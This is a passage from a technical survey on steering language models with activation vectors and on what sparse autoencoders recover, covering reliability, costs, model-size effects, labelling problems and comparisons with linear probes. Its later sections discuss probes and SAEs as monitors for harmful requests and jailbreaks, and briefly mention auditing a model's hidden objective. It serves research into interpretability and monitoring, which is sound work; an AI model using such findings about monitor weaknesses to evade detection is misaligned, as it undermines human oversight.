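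Steering can fail when the added vector is too large. Later layers learned to process the activations that occur in training, and a large added vector produces activations unlike any of those. Most models also rescale each activation to a standard length before a layer processes it. If the original activation has length 10 and the added vector has length 30 at right angles to it, the original content ends up at about 32% of the size it would have without steering. The later layers then receive much the same input at every steered token, which may be why heavily steered models repeat themselves. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives an example with an SAE latent for hair. At a moderate strength, Gemma 2 continued "She saw" with a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess. At a high strength, it only repeated the word "hair".

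### From single prompts to persona vectors

Contrastive activation addition, Inference-Time Intervention and steering with a single pair of prompts all date from 2023. Persona vectors came later and automate the choice of examples, so the operator only has to describe a personality trait. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes subtracting the vector to suppress a trait that fine-tuning introduced by accident, or using it to monitor how strongly the trait is present. Later work made two vectors for each of the "Big Five" personality dimensions, one for each end of the scale, and combined them to control several traits at once. Since a persona vector is still a difference of means, there is no obvious reason to expect it to avoid the problems that researchers have found with such vectors.

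### How often steering works backwards

A steering vector can work on average and still fail on many inputs. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) measured the effect on each input separately and found that in many of its datasets, steering moved almost half the inputs away from the intended behaviour. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) tried several prompt formats for making the vectors. Every format raised the average score but also shifted 29% to 43% of samples in the wrong direction. On the six least steerable datasets, the share was around half.

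The formula above can't produce this result if u is fixed, because α(u·v) is then the same for every input. One explanation is that u varies, because the later layers are nonlinear and the direction they respond to depends on the activation they receive. Another is that the vector contains something besides the intended behaviour. These tests are mostly multiple-choice questions. Suppose a vector raises the score of the intended answer by 1 and also raises the score of whichever answer is labelled (A) by 2. The intended answer then gains 3 points on the other answer when it is labelled (A), but loses 1 point when it is labelled (B). Steering therefore makes the intended answer less likely on half the questions, even though the average effect is positive. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* found that such format effects accounted for much of the variation in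 some datasets, but in others most of it remained unexplained.

An operator can partly predict which steering vectors will fail. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* found that when the activation differences from individual example pairs point in similar directions, the vector has larger effects and less often has the opposite of its intended effect. A follow-up, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), found that the direction of vectors from such datasets also stabilizes after fewer examples. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) similarly found, across model families, that steering works better when the positive and negative activations are well separated.

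How well steering works also depends heavily on the concept. Billa compared 24 concepts, each with two possible answers, and measured how often applying the model's output matrix to an intermediate activation gave the right answer. A concept's best score across all layers correlated with how well steering worked, at 0.86 to 0.91 depending on the model. On Llama-3.1-8B, steering towards a continent raised the probability of the target answer by 0.77, while the typical change for concepts such as whether a number is odd or even was below 0.01.

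Vectors can also fail when the kind of text changes. In *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025) made vectors from multiple-choice questions about traits such as honesty and power-seeking, then applied them to questions a user might realistically ask. They saw no clear effect in either of the two Llama 3 models they tested. Other steering methods are not obviously more reliable. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three related methods on up to 36 models and found that many models did not improve and some got worse.

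### What steering costs

*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) measures how much a model can be steered before it loses ability elsewhere. Raj steered seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, both up and down in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which gives 56 cases. For each case, Raj chose the layer where steering had the largest effect, then the strongest useful steering that kept the drop in scores on three general tests of knowledge and reasoning within a limit.

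With a limit of one percentage point, the procedure chose no steering in 32 of the 56 cases. Of the other 24 settings, only 9 had the intended effect and stayed within the limit on new questions. With a limit of three points, 40 of 55 settings passed both checks. The procedure requires statistical confidence that the loss is small, so some of the failures at the one-point limit may be due to too few test questions rather than real damage. Across all selected settings, steering raised the probability of the target answer by an average of 0.124.

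When steering was kept to the three-point limit on three tests, accuracy on a separate test of grade-school mathematics still fell by about 10 percentage points on average. That test had only 64 questions, and in 42 of the 56 cases the change could have been due to chance.

The effects on multiple-choice answers did not always carry over to free text either. Raj had another language model rate the answers to 24 open-ended prompts per behaviour on a scale from 0 to 4. The mean sycophancy rating was 1.35 with negative steering, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with positive steering. But steering towards refusal slightly lowered the refusal rating, from 2.62 to 2.51, and steering in either direction raised the hallucination rating from 1.86 to about 2.08.

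*Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) measured the trade-off between steering success and coherence in four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3 8B. The researchers steered the models towards simple topics such as chess, coffee and San Francisco, using 210 open-ended prompts whose answers could sensibly include any of the topics. They recorded how often the topic appeared, and had a language model judge whether the text was still grammatical, consistent and relevant. The same strength setting means different things for different methods, so they compared methods by how far each one moved the activation.

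Even in this easy setting, steering often made the text less coherent, and simple prompting did better. The most successful method that edits activations was based on the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to an intermediate activation. This method can push the activation directly towards the word the researcher wants to see. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that probes and steering vectors did worse because they pick up accidental correlations in their training examples, and that SAEs did worse because their latents are often mislabeled.

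### AxBench and the case for sparse autoencoders

*AxBench* (2025) tests many more concepts on a harder task. The model must follow an ordinary instruction while also bringing in a concept that is usually unrelated to it. One AxBench item, shown in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025), asks for a list of minor houses in *A Song of Ice and Fire*, and the concept to bring in is online gambling and casinos.

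A language model rates each response 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (c), for following the instruction (i) and for fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f).

A response with ratings of 1, 2 and 2 scores 1.5. If any rating is zero, the whole score is zero, so a steered model gets no credit for mentioning casinos if it ignores the question.

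The table shows scores for the assistant version of Gemma 2 9B. The first six rows are from AxBench, and the last two are from Arad and colleagues' rerun.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT (finetuning a small edit to the activations) | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA (finetuning a small set of added weights) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 (a steering direction trained on labelled examples) | 0.630 | 0.401 |
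| Difference of means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE latent | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE latent, rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE latent, rerun, keeping only latents with a strong effect on the output | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Prompting performed best by a wide margin, and the ordinary difference of means beat the SAE at both layers. Prompting has an advantage because developers train assistant models to follow instructions, but it is still a relevant comparison because anyone deciding how to control a model can use it.

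Arad and colleagues argue that AxBench chose the wrong latents. A label based on the text that activates a latent doesn't show what amplifying the latent does. They therefore amplified each latent on a neutral prompt and checked whether the words associated with its dictionary vector became more likely. Latents that respond to input words were common in the first half of the network, latents that promote output words were common in the last third, and few latents did both.

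When latents were selected by their effect on the output, SAE steering scored about three times as high as AxBench had reported. Only part of that gain came from selection, because the rerun scored higher than AxBench even without it. Compared with the rerun's unselected results, selection improved scores by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. Selection also drops concepts whose latents fail the check, while the other methods in the table were scored on every concept.

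Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replied to AxBench in *Steering LLMs?* by relabelling the latents. AxBench had used labels written by language models and taken from Neuronpedia, a public database. Jørgensen and Hansen instead used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites where users tag posts by topic. A latent that was active mainly in posts tagged "baseball" got the label "baseball". They kept up to 50 of the best matches for each website and tuned the steering strength separately for each latent, whereas AxBench had used one strength for all latents.

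On several of the websites, these latents scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA result, but below prompting. Some of the improvement may come from simpler concepts, because prompting also scored higher with the new labels. However, steering nearly matched prompting at including the concept, which it had not done with the Neuronpedia labels. This suggests bad labels had lowered the SAEs' scores.

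The two replies show that AxBench underestimated what well-chosen SAE latents can do. But both studies selected the latents that worked, so they don't establish that an SAE has a usable latent for every concept an operator wants. Jørgensen and Hansen also needed labelled data, even though the main advantage of SAEs was supposed to be that they don't need labels.

Choosing latents remains difficult. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that picking the latents most correlated with a behaviour doesn't give the best steering. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) used how close other dictionary vectors are to a latent's own to predict how much strength the latent needs, with modest success (AUROC between 0.61 and 0.82).

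### Are larger models harder to steer?

The most direct evidence that they are comes from Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*. They applied contrastive activation addition to the Llama 2 chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, using multiple-choice questions in which one answer refuses a harmful request. They tried every layer and fitted a curve to the largest effect in each model:

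y = 0.081 + 2.4e^(−0.42x),

where x is the number of parameters in billions. The curve gives about 0.21 for the smallest model, 0.09 for the middle one and 0.08 for the largest.

This is weak support for a scaling law. The curve has three adjustable constants and there are only three models, so it could fit closely even if the law were wrong. Nearly all of the fall is between 7 and 13 billion parameters, with almost none between 13 and 70 billion. The study also covers only one behaviour, and it varied the layer but not the steering strength.

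The steering strength, α, could account for much of the result. Typical activation lengths differ between models, so the same α can have a much larger relative effect on the activations of one model than on those of another. Raj corrects for this by reporting the length of the added vector as a share of the typical activation length at that layer. Without this correction, a model can look resistant to steering only because the added vector was small relative to its activations.

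Hao and colleagues' results suggest this matters in practice. They compared Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters at many steering strengths and averaged the results over several behaviours. On multiple-choice questions like those used to make the vectors, positive steering increased the target behaviour at strengths up to 2 in the smaller model and up to 6 in the larger one. The peak effect was the same in both models. If they had tested both only at one low strength, the larger model would have looked harder to steer.

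They also conclude that steering damages larger models less, because the 70-billion-parameter model stayed coherent at higher strengths. That may be the same effect again, if a given strength steers the larger model less. Their results on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, are evidence against that conclusion. At strength 2, with vectors made from 89 examples, the larger model's score fell by 8.4% while the smaller model's rose by 3.7%.

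In much smaller models, steering improved with size. Billa tested five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters on 23 concepts. The number of steerable concepts rose from 5 to 9 but stopped growing after 2.8 billion parameters. The average increase in the target answer's probability rose from 0.011 to 0.037. Some of this improvement probably occurred because the concepts are factual, and steering can't bring out an answer that a small model never learned to represent.

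A larger model might also recover from steering partway through a response. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models ordinary questions while amplifying an unrelated SAE latent. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain how to calculate a probability, but the latent made it write about standing, sitting and lying down. It then stopped, wrote that it had made a mistake, and gave a mostly relevant answer while the steering was still active.

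Llama-3.3-70B restarted in this way and improved its answer in 3.8% of responses. The rate was below 1% in each of the other four models, which had 2 to 27 billion parameters. Without steering, none of the models restarted in 7,892 trials. Adding an instruction to get back on track after going off-topic raised Llama-3.3-70B's rate to 14.8%.

McKenzie and colleagues adjusted the steering strength for each latent so that first attempts scored about the same on average, which largely removes the problem with Ali and colleagues' comparison. But the five models come from different families and were trained differently, and the researchers steered the largest model at an earlier relative depth than the others. They say they can't separate the effect of size from those of architecture and training. Even in the largest model, about 96% of responses showed no successful restart, though the study didn't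 count corrections the model made without announcing them.

This evidence doesn't establish that steering gets weaker as models grow. The clearest decline could easily come from using a fixed steering strength, and the comparison that varied the strength found the same peak effect at 8 and 70 billion parameters. A better test would search over layers and strengths at several sizes within one model family, with the same limit on lost ability at each size. None of these studies does that, and none compares sizes beyond 70 billion parameters. There is therefore much less evidence about the effect of size on steering than on probes.

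### What a successful intervention proves

If steering changes the output, later layers respond to the added vector, but this doesn't show that the model normally uses that direction. In the example at the start of this section, v overlaps with the reader's direction u by only 0.3. If both vectors have length 1, 91% of v's squared length is orthogonal to u, possibly in a direction along which the model's own activations never vary. Adding 10v would still raise the logit by 3.

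In Raj's controls, random directions of the same length had almost no effect on the target behaviours, and neither did vectors made from the same examples with their labels shuffled. The steering effect must therefore depend on the contrast between the examples. But as Raj notes, this doesn't show that the resulting vector is the model's own representation of the behaviour. For example, Marks and Tegmark's vector for likely text changed truth judgements even though it wasn't a truth direction.

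Arad and colleagues found a similar gap. A latent that promotes the word "hair" can steer a model towards hair even when a different latent detects hair in the input. Bhalla and colleagues describe this as a general problem for interpretability, since the features that predict a behaviour can differ from those that control it.

Removing a direction gives better evidence that the model uses it. McKenzie and colleagues found 26 latents whose activity differed between on-topic and off-topic responses, and set them to zero while steering Llama-3.3-70B. The rate of successful self-correction fell from 3.8% to 2.8%, while removing random latents did not reduce the model's attempts to correct itself. Those 26 latents therefore seem to contribute to self-correction, but without them the model still successfully corrected itself nearly three quarters as often.

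## What do sparse autoencoders recover, and does a larger model make it harder?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find many latents that people can recognise, even in large models. But they leave part of each activation unexplained, and which latents they find depends partly on the SAE's width and random initialisation. Researchers have measured one way in which larger models make the job harder. With the same number of active latents, an SAE has to be wider to reach the same reconstruction error. When researchers already know which concept they want to detect, a linear probe usually does better than an SAE.

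### Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

Anthropic researchers reported in 2023 that SAEs could find recognisable latents in a one-layer transformer. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream at the middle layer, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

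The share of dead latents rose from 2% in the smallest SAE to 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which left about 12 million working latents out of 34 million. The eightfold increase in width from the middle SAE to the largest therefore gave only about 4.3 times as many working latents. Only 7% of the latents were dead in the GPT-4 SAE that Gao and colleagues trained, so the higher shares were probably due more to the training method than to anything about Claude.

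The best-known latent in the largest Claude SAE responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 of the latent's activations on how well they matched that description. The strong activations all matched. Weaker ones also occurred on similar bridges and other tourist attractions. The latent responded to pictures of the bridge too, although the SAE's training data contained only text. Anthropic briefly let the public talk to "Golden Gate Claude", a version of the model that had this latent amplified and kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

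The rating test shows that the bridge is present when the latent is strongly active. The latent could still be inactive in some cases where the bridge is present, which the researchers found harder to measure. They also chose easily interpreted latents for this test, so the result doesn't describe a typical latent.

Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that their set of latents is incomplete. They found that the less often a concept occurs, the larger a dictionary must be to have a latent for it. This could be a problem for safety work, because the most important concepts there may be rare in ordinary text.

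Both language models are now several generations old, but the 2024 results still matter because they showed that researchers could train SAEs on commercial models.

### What extra latents buy

Gao and colleagues fitted a law for the reconstruction error of GPT-4 SAEs with n latents, of which k are active:

L(n, k) = exp(α + β_k log k + β_n log n + γ log k log n) + exp(ζ + η log k)

L is the squared reconstruction error divided by the squared error from always guessing the mean activation. It is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 when the reconstruction is no better than guessing the mean.

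The first term is the reducible error, which shrinks as the dictionary gets wider. The constants α = −0.50 and β_k = 0.26 affect its level, while β_n = −0.017 and γ = −0.042 set how quickly it falls with n. Since γ multiplies the product of log n and log k, extra width helps more when more latents are active. The second term is a floor that width doesn't change, because it doesn't contain n. With ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085, the floor falls slowly as k rises.

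At k = 32, log k is about 3.47, and the exponent on n is −0.017 − 0.042 × 3.47 = −0.163. The law becomes

L = 1.49 n^(−0.163) + 0.199.

The table gives the predicted error as the reducible part plus the floor. Its last row extrapolates to 16 times the width of the largest SAE in the study.

| Latents | k = 32 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million (2²⁰) | 0.157 + 0.199 = 0.356 | 0.100 + 0.177 = 0.277 |
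| 17 million (2²⁴) | 0.100 + 0.199 = 0.299 | 0.054 + 0.177 = 0.231 |
| 268 million (2²⁸) | 0.064 + 0.199 = 0.263 | 0.029 + 0.177 = 0.206 |

Increasing the number of latents from 1 million to 17 million at k = 32 removes more than a third of the reducible error. But the total error falls by only 16%, from about 0.36 to 0.30, because adding latents doesn't reduce the rest. Halving the reducible error takes about 71 times as many latents.

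Wider SAEs also need more training data. In the GPT-4 experiments, the number of tokens needed for training to converge grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of latents, so an SAE with 16 times as many latents needs about six times as many tokens. Training compute is roughly proportional to latents times tokens, so the wider SAE needs almost 100 times as much compute.

Allowing more active latents per token (a higher k) reduces the error with less compute than adding latents to the SAE. An SAE with 1 million latents and k = 128 has a lower predicted error than one with 17 million latents and k = 32. With the smaller SAE, though, a researcher has four times as many active latents to interpret on each token, and Gao and colleagues found that simple text patterns describe the latents less well as k rises. The law also holds only for small k, because reconstruction becomes trivial when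 k approaches the number of dimensions in the activation.

### Larger subject models

To test the effect of model size, Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on a series of models that share GPT-4's architecture and training setup. With k fixed at 32, larger models needed more latents to reach the same error. Each doubling of the number of latents also removed a smaller share of the error in larger models.

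With a lower exponent, reducing the error takes many more latents. If the exponent fell from 0.163 to a hypothetical 0.12, halving the reducible error would take about 320 times as many latents instead of 71.

This is compatible with Wu and Wei's finding that linear probes have lower error on larger models. A truth probe needs one direction that separates true statements from false ones, while an SAE has to reconstruct the whole activation, including everything else the model represents about the token. A larger model may therefore represent truth more clearly and still have far more features for an SAE to recover.

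Part of the difficulty may come from keeping k at 32. If a larger model represents more features on each token, a fixed limit leaves more of them out, and an SAE with a larger k might recover some of the loss. The comparison also covers only one model family at one relative depth, so it is weaker evidence about the effect of size than the probe results, which cover several families.

Reconstruction error alone doesn't show how much the part an SAE misses matters to the model. Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with reconstructions from their largest SAE and measured how well the model still predicted text. The loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

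A more common measure, which compares the damage from the SAE with the damage from setting all the activations to zero, gives the same SAE a score of 98.2%. Zeroing the residual stream ruins the model's predictions, so even a poor reconstruction scores well. The compute measure is more informative. It shows that the reconstruction loses about as much predictive ability as the last tenfold increase in training compute added, though it doesn't show which abilities get worse.

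### What the remaining error may consist of

Some of the error comes from features that the SAE hasn't learned yet. Suppose the SAE has no latent for a feature whose direction d is a unit vector orthogonal to the other active features. The error then includes (d·h)d, the part of the activation h along d. This part is a linear function of h, so a linear map from activations to errors could predict it.

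Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted such a map for SAEs on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. They used about 150,000 activations for fitting and 97,000 others for testing. The map explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. They call the rest nonlinear error.

As the dictionary grew, the linearly predictable part shrank, as expected if the SAE were learning missing features. At the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant as the dictionary widened at a given sparsity. It fell somewhat at other layers, although there were fewer SAEs to compare there. If the middle-layer pattern continues, widening the dictionary will eventually stop helping much.

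The nonlinear error also seems harder to break down into latents. Engels and colleagues trained a separate SAE on each part of the error. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its latents scored about five percentage points lower on an automated interpretability test. These differences are modest, so the nonlinear part could still contain some ordinary features.

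A better method for choosing the active latents reduced the total error by 3% to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part, so the floor probably isn't just a weakness of the encoder. Adding the nonlinear part back into the reconstructions improved the model's predictions about as much as its size would suggest, which means it isn't noise with no effect on the model's output.

In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) propose that the shape of the set of activations explains both the floor and the slow gains from width. They focus on the set's intrinsic dimension and curvature. The intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways an activation can vary locally within the set. It is 1 for a curve, no matter how many numbers each activation has. Curvature measures how quickly the set bends away from a flat approximation.

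To see why these properties matter, suppose the activations lie on a circle of radius 1 and the SAE may use only one latent at a time. With eight evenly spaced dictionary vectors, the worst-placed activation is 22.5° from the nearest vector, and its squared error is sin²(22.5°), or about 0.15. With 16 vectors, the error falls to about 0.04. Halving the spacing takes twice as many vectors on a circle, four times as many on the surface of a sphere, and about 2^d times as many in d dimensions, so a high intrinsic dimension slows the gain from width. The SAE needs several vectors because the circle is curved; one vector could reconstruct every activation along a straight line out from the origin. Some features in real language models are circular.

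Zaher and colleagues used 844 publicly released SAEs to fit a law for how error falls with SAE width at each of the 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the 9B model, curvature alone accounted for 93% of the variation between layers in how quickly error fell, and intrinsic dimension alone for 81%. In both models, the two measures together also predicted layers left out of the fit better than formulas based on depth alone.

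Curvature and intrinsic dimension are strongly correlated in the Gemma models, so the researchers separated their effects by generating 150 artificial datasets in which the two varied independently. Among the datasets with at least seven intrinsic dimensions, intrinsic dimension alone explained 82% of the variation in how fast error fell with width, compared with 9% for curvature. Curvature better predicted the error left at the largest width, explaining 51% of the variation compared with 23% for intrinsic dimension. The SAEs reconstructed perfectly flat datasets almost without error, but this was an easy test because they could use 32 active latents and no dataset had more than 16 intrinsic dimensions.

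The study also suggests that Gao and colleagues' law may overestimate how much wider autoencoders help at other layers. Excluding the first few layers of the Gemma models, width helped most about five sixths of the way through the network, where Gao and colleagues took their GPT-4 activations. It helped less in the middle layers, and Templeton and colleagues used the middle layer of Claude.

None of these studies proves that a floor would remain at infinite width. Gao and colleagues' floor is a constant fitted to SAEs of finite width. Zaher and colleagues could fit a floor at only six layers, and for the artificial data they used the error at 4,096 latents instead. In the circle example, the error approaches zero as the number of vectors grows. Zaher and colleagues claim only that, at the widths people can train, extra width removes the remaining error slowly.

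Even if a huge SAE did remove the error, it might do so by covering one curved feature with hundreds of latents, each of which would be counted as a separate feature.

Geometry might also explain why larger models need wider SAEs. If larger models' activations have a higher intrinsic dimension, SAEs should improve more slowly with width, as Gao and colleagues found. But Zaher and colleagues analysed each of their two models separately, so their results don't test this explanation.

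### Feature splitting and absorption

The latents can fail to match the model's features even when reconstruction is good. One reason is feature splitting, where a single latent in a small SAE becomes two or more in a larger one. *A is for Absorption* (2024) studied splitting in latents for the first letter of a word. For the letter L, a probe using two latents did much better than a probe using one, so the SAE had divided the feature. For the letter N, a second latent added little.

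Splitting can be harmless if the new latents represent useful subcategories. Feature absorption is more troublesome. For example, the word "lion" might activate two features, one for words beginning with L, with direction d₁, and one for lions, with direction d₂. The SAE could represent the word with two active latents, whose vectors add up to d₁ + d₂. It could also learn d₁ + d₂ as the vector of its lion latent and leave the L latent off. Both options reconstruct the word equally well, but the second uses one fewer latent, so training for sparsity favours it.

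The L latent then responds to many words beginning with L but not to "lion". A researcher who labels it from the passages that activate it most would have no reason to expect the exception. The same problem could make a latent for deception miss particular kinds of deception.

*A is for Absorption* found higher rates of absorption in wider and sparser SAEs. Widening an SAE can therefore reduce reconstruction error while making individual latents worse detectors. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, found a possible example in Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B. When they replaced the outputs of the model's attention layers with SAE reconstructions, the SAEs with 65,000 latents preserved its performance less consistently than those with 16,000. The researchers suggest splitting and absorption as an explanation, but difficulty in training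 the larger SAEs could also be responsible.

Absorption may be fixable. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind think Matryoshka SAEs, which use a modified training loss, improve substantially on this problem.

Dense latents are another apparent defect that may reflect real features. SAEs are meant to find features that are rarely active, but they often contain latents that are active on more than 10% or even 50% of tokens. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) argues that these reflect real properties of the model's state, including the token's position in the text. Smith and colleagues showed that a different sparsity penalty can remove most dense latents while making reconstruction only slightly worse. If the latents represent features that really are active most of the time, removing them makes the dictionary less accurate.

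### How far two training runs agree

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random initial weights. With 131,000 latents on a feedforward network in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents were shared between runs. If SAEs simply uncovered the model's own features, the runs should have found nearly the same latents.

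The older ReLU SAEs gave more repeatable latents than the newer TopK ones, even at the same sparsity, although Gao and colleagues prefer TopK for its lower reconstruction error. Paulo and Belrose conclude that researchers should treat an SAE's latents as a useful way of dividing up the activations, not as a complete list of the features the model uses.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) makes the disagreement look less serious. This later study estimated how likely each latent was to reappear in another training run. The latents that reappeared reliably accounted for most of the autoencoder's ability to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. The others each had little effect, and most responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text.

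In artificial data where the researchers knew the true features, different runs could find the same small subspace but divide it into different latents, just as different pairs of axes can describe the same plane. The 30% figure therefore exaggerates how much two SAEs disagree about the important parts of an activation. But it means that a single latent from a single run may have no special status in the model.

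### Whether the labels mean what they seem to

An SAE with millions of latents has too many for people to label by hand, so researchers automate the labeling. A language model reads passages that activate a latent and writes a description of it. A language model then uses the description to predict where else the latent will be active, and the accuracy of these predictions is the latent's interpretability score.

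A description of a latent can score well even when it is too broad. Gao and colleagues mention a latent that activates at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop". A description that covers every occurrence of "stop" still got a high score, because the scoring method gave too little weight to cases where the description wrongly predicted activity. This problem gets worse in larger SAEs, whose latents are more specific.

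The score also fails a more basic check. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), it did not distinguish SAEs on trained language models from SAEs on transformers with random weights. A likely reason is that a random network's activations still depend on the input word, so an SAE can find a latent for a particular word. That latent is easy to describe even though the network has learned nothing. Probes have the same problem, since the random layers of Alain and Bengio's untrained digit network made digits easier for a probe to read.

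This finding means that an average interpretability score is poor evidence that SAE latents represent concepts the model has learned. Some latents in trained models do seem to represent more than words. For example, word identity can't readily explain a latent that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures.

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to reproduce the main Claude results with publicly available SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. They found interpretable latents and could steer the model with them, but the steering depended heavily on layer, strength and context. Latents with similar themes were also hard to tell apart. As the title suggests, a latent that seems to represent coffee can also respond to other things, such as coffins.

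In one Anthropic demonstration of the kind the replicators were trying to reproduce, Claude advised someone going to a nearby grocery shop to walk across the bridge, instead of just to walk, when a latent for transport infrastructure was set to five times its maximum. The replication shows that such examples are real but may not be typical. It used a different and probably much smaller subject model, so some of the fragility could be specific to its SAEs.

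### SAEs against linear probes

An SAE can also be judged by whether it helps with a practical task. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful requests to Google's Gemma 2 9B assistant. They had expected the SAEs to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe that uses only a few meaningful latents should be less likely to fit accidental patterns in the training data.

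The training set contained about 4,000 prompts, some with a jailbreak added. The generalisation test used prompts from different sources and two jailbreaks that were not in the training set. It also included harmless requests about harmful-looking text, such as a request to repeat it in capital letters. The ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on the generalisation test.

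A probe on a single latent couldn't fit the training set. A probe on about 20 latents did well on familiar prompts but did clearly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the SAE's full reconstructions. Its AUROC was lower than the ordinary probe's by 0.002 on familiar test prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. An SAE can therefore look adequate on familiar data but still discard information that a monitor needs on unfamiliar data.

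Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 classification datasets on topics from front-page headlines to logical entailment. For each dataset, they used validation data to choose the best of several ordinary methods, then checked whether adding SAE-based probes to the candidates improved the test results. With these probes added, they chose an SAE probe for 14 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. The SAE probes gave no meaningful advantage when labels were scarce or one class was rare, and on average they did worse than logistic regression when some labels were wrong.

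They also show that a weak baseline can make SAE probes look better than they are. SAE probes that used only the last token beat the ordinary methods on 2.2% of datasets. This rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could use each latent's highest value across the whole text while the ordinary probes were still limited to the last token. It fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also combine information from all the tokens.

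One dataset labels sentences by whether they contain the phrase "living room". A latent that seemed to represent living rooms had an AUROC of 0.99 on the English test sentences but only 0.64 when the researchers translated them into French. It didn't respond to the French phrase at all, which a user could not have learned from a description such as "mentions of living rooms". Some of the Claude latents do respond to a concept in several languages.

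Newer SAE designs had not solved the problem by early 2025. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs from the previous two years and found that the more recent ones did slightly better, but the difference could have been due to chance.

Sam Marks, co-author of *The Geometry of Truth*, objected to DeepMind's interpretation in a comment on the post. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not give better probes. Restricting a probe to a few latents helps only if the property is a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts, and "harmful request" may not be. The people who labelled the data decided what counts as harmful, and the model's concepts may not match their definition.

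This is a good objection to using probe scores to judge whether the latents are real features. It doesn't explain the loss in the reconstruction test, because the probe in that test could use the whole reconstruction, with no limit on the number of latents. Nor is it a reason for a developer to choose an SAE over a probe that takes less compute and detects harmful requests better.

Smith and colleagues made SAE research a lower priority after these results and other negative findings, such as the AxBench steering scores. They concluded that SAEs were unlikely to make models easy to understand with only a little more work, but not that SAEs are useless.

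### Finding what nobody was looking for

Supporters of SAEs reply that these tests measure the wrong thing. *Position* (2025) accepts that SAEs may be worse at detecting or changing a concept that the researcher has already chosen, but argues that they are valuable for using "to discover unknowns". For instance, an auditor could use an SAE to look for an unexpected property that biases a model's decisions.

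DeepMind's own project gives some support to this argument. When Smith and colleagues looked at which SAE latents best separated harmful from harmless prompts, one of the best seemed to respond to question marks. They then realised that only the harmless set contained questions. Without the SAE, they might not have noticed, and their linear probes could have learned to rely on question marks too. They corrected the data before comparing the two methods, so the probes that outperformed the SAEs were trained on data that an SAE had helped to fix.

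Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws in two datasets. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, the AI examples more often ended with a full stop. In a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a latent led them to many mislabeled examples. The results of a later vote among three language models differed from 25% of the labels.

But ordinary probes could find the same problems. The researchers ran a logistic regression probe for AI-written text over 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it responded most to punctuation. Logistic regression also picked out mislabelled sentences in the grammar dataset, though the single SAE latent was more accurate than logistic regression on those examples.

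Marks gives further examples of simple methods that rival SAEs. In an exercise where teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective, semantic search of the training data was a good alternative to SAEs. In another task, researchers used SAE latents to remove the influence of gender from an occupation classifier, but deleting gendered words also worked well. Marks still thinks using SAE latents this way could be valuable when no labelled data separates the unwanted concept from the intended one, because an ordinary probe can't be trained without such data.

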